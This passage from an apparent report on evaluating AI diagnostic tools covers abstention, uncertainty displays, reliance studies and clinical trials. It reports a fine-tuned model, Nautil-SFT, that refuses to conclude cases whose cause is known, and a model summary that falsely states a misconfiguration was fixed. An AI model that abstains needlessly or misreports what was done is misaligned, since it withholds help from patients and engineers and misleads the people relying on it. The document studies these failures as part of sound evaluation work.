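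Real searches are seldom either complete or worthless. Suppose a cause has probability p before the search, and the search would find a trace of it with probability c if it were present. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability of the cause falls to

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose a cause has a 50% probability before a search for its traces. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 33% when the search would catch half of those traces, and to 5% when it would catch 95%. It falls to 0 only if the search would catch all of them. An investigator who cannot estimate c, the share of traces the search would catch, should not let a model use "we found nothing" to rule out a cause.

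### A model that never concludes

A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on a test that contains only unanswerable cases. Adding answerable cases is not enough if the evaluator reports plain accuracy. In Nautil's main test set, a model that left every case undetermined would be right in 41 of 64 cases, or 64%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 100% on the undetermined cases and 0% on the rest.

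Nautil-SFT often leaves cases open even when the cause is known. It left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, more than any other model, but closed only 44.9% of the cases with a known cause. The gap was wider in fields outside its training. On 20 medical cases, it left open 92% of those without the confirming finding but closed only 25% of those with it. Gemini closed all of the cases with the confirming finding but left open only 33% of those without it.

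On 18 faults in computer services, all with a known cause, Nautil-SFT closed none and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B closed 94%. The untrained model's result isn't evidence of good judgment either, because it closed nearly everything. Test sets need cases with enough evidence to close and cases without it in every field. Otherwise, a model can score well by always closing or never closing.

Abstaining too often can do harm even when the written answer looks responsible. An outage continues while engineers run unnecessary checks, and a patient may have a second biopsy when the first was conclusive. Evaluators can test for excessive abstention by supplying the evidence that the model requests, such as a chest scan in the pneumonia case. If the model then diagnoses the tumour, it had abstained for lack of evidence, but if it asks for another test when the scan and a biopsy both show the tumour, it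 is abstaining excessively.

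## How to show uncertainty and evidence to the person who decides

A model may assign pneumonia a well-calibrated probability of 60% and name the scan that would confirm it or rule it out, but this information helps the patient only if the doctor notices and acts on it. A good display leads to appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

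### Two rates of reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. A single trust rating does not separate them.

Suppose doctors see 100 diagnoses from a model, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table compares three invented displays.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions out of 100 |
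|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 |
| The same warning on every diagnosis | 60 of 80 (75%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 69 |
| A warning mostly on wrong diagnoses | 70 of 80 (88%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 83 |

The general warning makes doctors 15 percentage points less likely to accept any diagnosis, right or wrong. They trust the model less but are no better at spotting its errors. Because right diagnoses are four times as common as wrong ones, the warning stops doctors from accepting 12 right diagnoses and only 3 wrong ones in every 100.

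If acceptance of right advice falls by a points and rejection of wrong advice rises by r points, the number of good decisions per 100 changes by

(1 − p) · r − p · a,

where p is the share of advice that is right. When a and r are equal, the warning helps only if the advice is wrong more than half the time. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong can therefore make a general warning look harmless, although the same warning would do damage with a more accurate model.

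Rejecting wrong advice is also different from finding the right answer. A doctor who doubts an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia and orders a scan has done well, even without identifying the tumour that is the real cause. Some experiments give credit only if the person goes on to choose the right answer, so their success rates look worse than those from experiments that count any rejection of wrong advice.

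### Hedging words

The simplest way to show uncertainty is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from a Microsoft chatbot in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. In two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but".

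| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal ones could be due to chance. We can estimate both rates of reliance from the table because the answers were yes or no and the AI was right half the time. With first-person hedges, people accepted about 98% of right answers, up from about 95%, and rejected about 48% of wrong answers, up from about 33%.

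This is surprising, since randomly placed hedges carry no information about which answers are wrong. They seem to have made people more careful with the system as a whole, since people in the first-person group did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). Extra care helped because they could search the internet, and people who relied on their own searches did better than those who had the AI. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

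When readers cannot check an answer for themselves, hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The participants could not see the piece the AI had chosen. With only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. Adding a precise description of the piece, and a hedge on the wrong placements only, reduced acceptance of wrong placements to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

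No real system could hedge this accurately, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. They also tried hedging according to the model's own stated uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions. Before adding hedges to a diagnostic tool, a developer should therefore check how well the underlying confidence estimate separates right from wrong diagnoses.

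Hedged advice can be at least as persuasive as confident advice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed a statement before and after reading an AI's response to it. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's view but led fewer of them to switch sides. When the AI expressed low confidence, people were more likely to move away from its view, often because they had misread which side it was on. The study measured belief rather than accuracy, but it suggests that a diagnostic report should name the leading diagnosis plainly before qualifying it, and that its developer should not assume the word "probably" will make readers cautious.

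### What "likely" and "70%" mean to a reader

Readers attach different probabilities to the same word, so they can act differently on the same report. Suppose a hospital's doctors agree to start a treatment when the probability of a disease is at least 75%, and a report calls the disease "likely". A doctor who takes the word to mean 60% will order another test, while one who takes it to mean 85% will treat.

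The meaning of words such as "probably" also depends heavily on context, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), and language models' use of them often fails to match the models' internal confidence. The model's choice of word and the reader's interpretation of it can therefore each distort the estimate.

Printing the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70%)", removes much of this ambiguity, but readers may still not know what the 70% refers to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young chatbot users about confidence percentages. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the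 answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact.

A sample of eight people, none chosen for medical or engineering expertise, cannot show how common each interpretation is among professionals. But a report can easily prevent the confusion by replacing "confidence: 70%" with a statement that about 7 in 10 past diagnoses with this score were right, if someone has checked this on similar cases.

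Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults, each of whom judged one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw confidence labelled as high or low, some saw it given as 85% or 30%, and others saw sources, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The indicators slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

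These were ratings of a chatbot, and nobody had to act on them. The fading effect is also less reassuring for diagnosis, because investigators may never learn the truth about an accident, and then nothing would correct a first impression that came from a badly calibrated "85%".

### A traffic light for doctors

The best test of a confidence display on doctors is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026 by Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier shown that planted errors mislead physicians even after training. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in using language models to two groups. All the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

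One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

- The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case.
- The second was a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. It was the average of ratings by three language models.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The cues probably helped, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much in practice.

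As in the earlier trial, the score averages all six cases, so if the gain came only from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those three. But physicians might also have gained by trusting sound advice more, and the average cannot show separately how often they relied on sound advice and how often they relied on wrong advice.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure never changed, so it could not have helped anyone tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. It could still have raised scores by making physicians more careful overall, as the random hedges seem to have done for Kim's participants. The coloured light could have helped by pointing to the flawed recommendations, or just by reminding physicians again that the model makes mistakes. Separating these effects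 would take at least four groups: no cue, the benchmark figure alone, the light alone, and both. A fifth group that saw randomly coloured lights would show whether the colour had to be accurate.

Under the trial's registered protocol, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models give a rating of 100%. The protocol lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one model rated its own advice.

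Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. If the three raters give a flawed recommendation 40%, 50% and 60%, the average is 50% and the light is red. If they all share the adviser's mistake and give the recommendation 92%, 95% and 98%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. Most sound advice would probably get an orange light too. The doctor then has a wrong diagnosis that independent opinions appear to support.

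Shared errors were probably rarer in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In everyday use it would rate its own mistakes, which it is more likely to miss. The 7.6 points may therefore overstate the light's benefit when errors arise naturally.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Ratings of 99%, 99% and 57% have the same average as three ratings of 85%, but in the first case one model has found something wrong. A display could show the lowest rating and that model's objection, which would give the doctor something specific to check.

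### Ranked alternatives and written reasons

A single number does not show a doctor what else the disease might be. A ranked list of possible diagnoses does, but it did badly in the radiology experiment described earlier. Spitzer and colleagues took the cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed each diagnosis in their own words. They had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, and between 23 and 30 of them saw each format.

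The table adds how they treated GPT-4's right diagnoses. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Output from GPT-4 | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Wrong diagnoses among the 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 69–75% | 5 |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 20–37% | 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 70% | 4 |

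Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's written reasoning rejected far more of its wrong diagnoses than those who saw a ranked list, but only as many as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They conclude that written reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but the comparison with a bare diagnosis doesn't support this. The advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis seems to come from radiologists accepting right diagnoses slightly more often, and from GPT-4 being right in one more case. The rejection rates are also based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, so one unusually convincing error could change them a lot.

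Length does not explain why the list did worse, since the lists and the reasoning were both around 200 words. Radiologists rated all the formats as similarly helpful, so a developer who only asked users which format helped would have missed the difference.

A list might mislead less if it gave a probability for each diagnosis, left some probability for other causes, and named the finding that would distinguish the top two. For the patient with the chest shadow, it could give pneumonia 60%, a tumour 25% and other causes 15%, and add that a scan would help distinguish the first two. Spitzer and colleagues did not test such a list. Percentages alone may not be enough, because wrong advice still misled medical students in the earlier prescribing experiment when the model gave its top two choices with percentages.

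*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons with probabilities on two tasks. People found the missing panel in a visual pattern in one task and answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test in the other. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and 20 people saw each display. An error counted as corrected only if the person then chose the right answer.

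| Display | Visual puzzles: right advice accepted | Visual puzzles: errors corrected | Verbal logic: right advice accepted | Verbal logic: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer with probabilities for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, showing reasons clearly worked best. People who saw reasons answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for explanations written by experts, 48.5% for the answer alone, and 47.0% for probabilities. On the puzzles, people did slightly better with probabilities, but the differences between displays could be due to chance.

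A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check than a verbal argument, because the reader has to find each feature in the picture and decide whether the description fits. The users' own ability may also matter. Without an AI, people solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many could not have found the right answer even if they had doubted the AI's. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons and a specialised network supplied the probabilities, while ChatGPT-5 supplied both for the logic questions. Better reasons from a newer model could account for part of the gap between the tasks.

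This comparison helps explain the conflicting results on doctors. In the skin-disease experiment, where the evidence was an image, physicians did best with a prediction alone. In radiology, reasons had no significant advantage in cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. An outage report that gives reasons based on log entries is closer to the logic questions, so its reasons may help engineers more, although none of these studies tested engineers. The reader's knowledge also matters. The medical students who saw reasons for wrong prescriptions were reading a verbal argument, but they often lacked the expertise to spot its errors.

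Even the best display left more than half of the AI's errors on the logic questions uncorrected. People also made poor use of the probabilities on the puzzles, where they scored 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have scored 69.5%. The rule takes the AI's answer when its top probability is well ahead of the second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. They calculated this score after the experiment from the same responses, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

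### Revealing advice in stages

A system can also hold back part of its advice until the person has formed a view. In another puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
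| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised only their confidence, so someone who measured nothing else would have wrongly concluded that it improved their judgments.

In the experiment, people had about 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted their first answer for each extra point of confidence they had in it. Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's can therefore protect a correct diagnosis, but it can also make a doctor who is confidently wrong harder to correct. The experiment had no group that saw everything at once, so it does not show that presenting information in stages leads to better decisions. For a diagnostic tool, the better order depends on whether the doctor or the model is more often right when they disagree.

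### Links to the evidence

The reader can inspect evidence, unlike a confidence rating. In a survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 US chatbot users, reviewing the sources was among the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

Yet a citation can raise trust even if nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check, so the experiment does not show whether checking lowered trust.

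*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. When answers came with sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The two findings are compatible because the second study measured which answers people accepted, while the first measured how much people said they trusted them. The quality of the sources probably matters too. According to the second study, junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

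People often don't open linked sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Some people read only the title. One of Kim's participants said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer."

In the *Show me the evidence* experiment, 208 participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it, a certainty score and two documents of evidence that opened on the same screen with one click. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without a written explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed weak.

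Evidence that people call something useful is weaker than evidence that it improves their decisions. Two short documents are also much easier to read than a patient's full record or a day of server logs. For a diagnosis, the nearest equivalent is to put the exact line or reading beside the claim it supports, so that the person deciding can check it in seconds.

That line should include whatever weakens the evidence. In the Gorham accident, a link from "engine failure" to "No. 2 cylinder: below 50 psi" would probably have made the unsupported conclusion more convincing, because the reading is real. A better display would add that the mechanic ran the test unsupervised after working on the aircraft. It would also label "the engine failed in flight" as an inference that no item in the file establishes.

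## How to test a diagnostic system with the people who will use it

Written cases test a model on a complete set of facts. In practice, a person has to supply those facts, understand the answer and decide what to do about it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops when members of the public do this. Their 1,298 British participants were worse at naming possible illnesses with a language model than without one, although the models did very well alone.

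### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that a person might face at home, such as a 20-year-old student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

Participants read a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers at the University of Oxford randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

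The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions, with no user involved. The table shows how often the model named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

With every model, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. On average, the rate fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about 69% in their conversations with users, and to about half of that in users' final answers.

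Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to explain the first drop. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Part of the drop may also come from what people asked, since a user who asks only whether to see a doctor can get good advice that names no disease.

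The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users reported an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

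The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a response to the situation. About 43% of all their choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so even a user who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

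### Why exam questions and simulated users missed the problem

Developers often rely on medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready. Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing-exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant findings and a short list of answers, so it skips both steps at which the Oxford participants lost information.

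The researchers simulated users by having one model play the patient and consult another in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right response or all chose the wrong one.

The simulated users' scores were too high, and they also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. Simulated users' success at naming conditions in a scenario had no relationship to real users' success, and for the choice of response the relationship was weak. This is probably because a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and describes it in much the same way each time, whereas real people leave out different things.

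### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford study's main limit is that all three of its models are now old. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so how far the gap has narrowed is unknown. Greater medical knowledge could not have narrowed it much, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95% of the scenarios when they had all the facts. Nearly all the improvement would have to come from asking for missing symptoms and giving clearer answers. Newer models may well be better at both, but only a test with users can show that.

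Research on a newer consumer product has not included users. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises the public on symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on written cases. The best-known result was that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from 33 of 64 answers to only four written cases, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. It also argues that the required answer format accounts for some of the failures. If the answer format can change the result, a test should let the model reply in the form that users will see.

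### What a written case leaves out

Testing a system on written cases leaves out a large part of diagnosis, because someone has already chosen the facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study of 80 outpatients. For 66 of them, the patient's history was enough for the doctor to reach the diagnosis that was finally accepted. A test on computer outages has the same gap if the test file already contains the right logs, because an engineer on call has to decide which of several thousand measurements to give the model.

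A system that asks questions can recover some missing facts, but how it and the user communicate also matters. Google's experimental system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot with patient actors in which an automated grader gave primary care physicians 57.5% for history-taking when they had to type and 77.5% when they could speak. AMIE scored 78.3% in both conditions. A text-only comparison would have shown a large advantage for AMIE, mostly because typing hindered the physicians.

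Time pressure affects both the tool and its user. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions as they make them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that commented only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda also chose a faster model because late advice was of little use, although a test on written cases would have favoured slower models that reason at length.

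Users also bring their own beliefs to the conversation, so someone who suspects stress asks about stress. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier research which found that models recommend less urgent care when the prompt mentions that family or friends think the symptoms are minor. A user's belief can therefore influence the model's answer, which the user may then mistake for independent confirmation.

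Finally, answers to test cases have no consequences, whereas people may act on the answers they get in everyday use. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), a US-focused web survey, found that about half of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice, and about a fifth cross-checked it. In ordinary chats on all subjects, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers they could have checked. The logs do not record whether people looked elsewhere, so the real rate of checking is probably higher. Even so, an experiment that tells participants to evaluate each answer carefully is likely to produce more checking than everyday use.

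### Clinicians with written and simulated cases

Research on doctors usually starts from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described earlier, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on written cases, although the model alone did much better. Because the physicians had the complete case, they must have lost most of the model's advantage through the questions they asked it or how they used its replies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports that a later trial, which gave physicians the information in stages, found a modest benefit from GPT-4.

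More recent models have produced larger gains on written cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians in China to diagnose 40 rare diseases, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. They chose the model from three leading ones of late 2025, each of which had diagnosed 90% of the cases correctly.

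| Physicians | Alone | After seeing the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 at intermediate level | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Both groups improved greatly but still did worse than the model. The physicians did not have to gather facts or write a prompt, so the remaining difference comes from physicians who read a correct suggestion and did not adopt it. The study probably overstates the benefit in practice. The physicians saw the same cases twice on one day, with no comparison group that took a second look without the model's help. They also could not consult references in either round, whereas a doctor in a clinic who suspects a rare disease can look it up.

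Cusacovich and colleagues ran a test that was closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which revealed symptoms only when asked. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

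The doctors' lists contained the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. Their first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer. The comparison favours the assistant because doctors without it could not use any reference material. At least one of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

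The study's most useful feature for other evaluators is how it measured overreliance. The assistant also produced suggestions in the unassisted consultations, but the software hid them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it. Without this comparison, all 57% would have looked like overreliance, although many of those doctors would probably have made the same mistake alone. The adjusted difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37, so the evidence of overreliance is suggestive but not conclusive.

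The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to lower accuracy slightly on the easiest. Much of this pattern may be an artefact of how the researchers rated difficulty. They rated a case as hard if doctors in the unassisted group had often missed it, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If all three doctors happened to miss a case, accuracy without the assistant was zero, so the assistant could not appear to lower it. The reverse applied to cases that all three got right. Evaluators who want to know where a tool helps should rate the difficulty of the cases before the test.

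### Trials in working clinics

AI Consult has had the largest tests in real care. Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check it in the background. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice that the clinician may open, and red if it finds a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

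Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may mistake a better record for a better diagnosis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

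A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

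Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the result so much because chance had spread the groups unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Given these results, a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Reviewers again rated the notes in the AI group higher, including for the appropriateness of the diagnoses.

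In the trial, expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%. Laboratory experiments with planted errors have mostly found that people accept too much bad advice. At Penda, the larger problem seems to have been that busy clinicians did not act on good advice, which a test that counts only accepted errors would miss.

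Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to. The clinic sent the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to the clinician who would see the patient.

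Eight weeks later, three physicians established the final diagnosis from the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. These results suggest that a system leading the interview can obtain much of the information the Oxford participants left out. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the patients, models and scoring differed. The Boston study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems.

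The study may have overstated AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which usually came from a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. If the clinician adopted a wrong diagnosis from the list, AMIE would be counted as correct. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed. Such errors could explain the difference, but the tested cases may also have been harder. The study also doesn't show whether AMIE improved care, because it had no comparison group of patients seen without AMIE.

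In an exploratory analysis of calibration, the researchers extracted AMIE's probabilities from its written reasoning at each point in the conversation. Its confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis. Higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy, so a clinician who took AMIE's rising confidence as a sign that it was nearing the right diagnosis would have been misled.

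### Evidence from technical operations

Companies have published much less about how well their engineers work with models. PACE-LM and JustDiag, the studies of real outages described earlier, compared a model's diagnoses with the causes that engineers had recorded. This measures whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether engineers who read it restored the service sooner or took fewer wrong actions. No company appears to have published a controlled comparison of those outcomes.

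*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's own study of a related task, summarising security incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarised 50 of the company's closed incidents, such as malware infections and exposed passwords, from the investigators' notes. Google's security analysts compared its summaries with those colleagues had written at the time, without labels to show which was which.

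The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. One analyst objected to a false statement that a "misconfiguration was fixed". During a live outage, an error like this could lead a team to stop working on the problem.

When analysts edited the model's draft, two other analysts preferred the result to the original summary in 77% of cases and the original in 11%. This is weaker evidence for people and models working together than it looks, because the editors had different working conditions as well as a draft. The original authors had been handling a live incident, while the editors were taking part in a study and knew that they should write a complete summary. The researchers also had analysts write summaries from a blank page under study conditions, and comparing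 the edited drafts with those would have better isolated the draft's contribution.

The study measured summaries of finished investigations, and summarizing is easier than finding a cause. All the necessary information was already in the notes, and the analysts had as much time as they wanted.

### A staged test plan

An evaluator can start with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and continue only if the system passes. The plan has four stages.

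| Stage | Who sees the output | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Evaluators only | Accuracy, calibration, grounding and abstention on known cases |
| Silent running | Evaluators only | Performance on current cases and live data |
| Simulation with planted errors | The intended users | Whether people use good advice and catch bad advice |
| Randomised rollout | Some users, in real work | Whether decisions and outcomes improve |

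A test on past cases should give the system only the information that was available when somebody had to decide. Including a scan ordered two days later would give it the benefit of hindsight. The evaluator should also keep the gaps and contradictions in the original notes, and prefer cases that became public after the model's training, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers.

Finding no unsafe advice in a small sample is only weak evidence of safety. Penda reviewed 100 early outputs of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that its reviewers could assess. The true rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper limit). Penda has about 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate could affect 30 patients a day. In the later trial, the experts judged 4.2% of the advice in red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

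The next step is a silent run, in which the system receives live data but nobody acts on its diagnoses. This reveals problems that tests on prepared files miss, such as missing readings, a changed mix of cases, or an answer that arrives after the doctor has already prescribed. The evaluator can also count how many alerts a clinician or engineer would have received in a shift.

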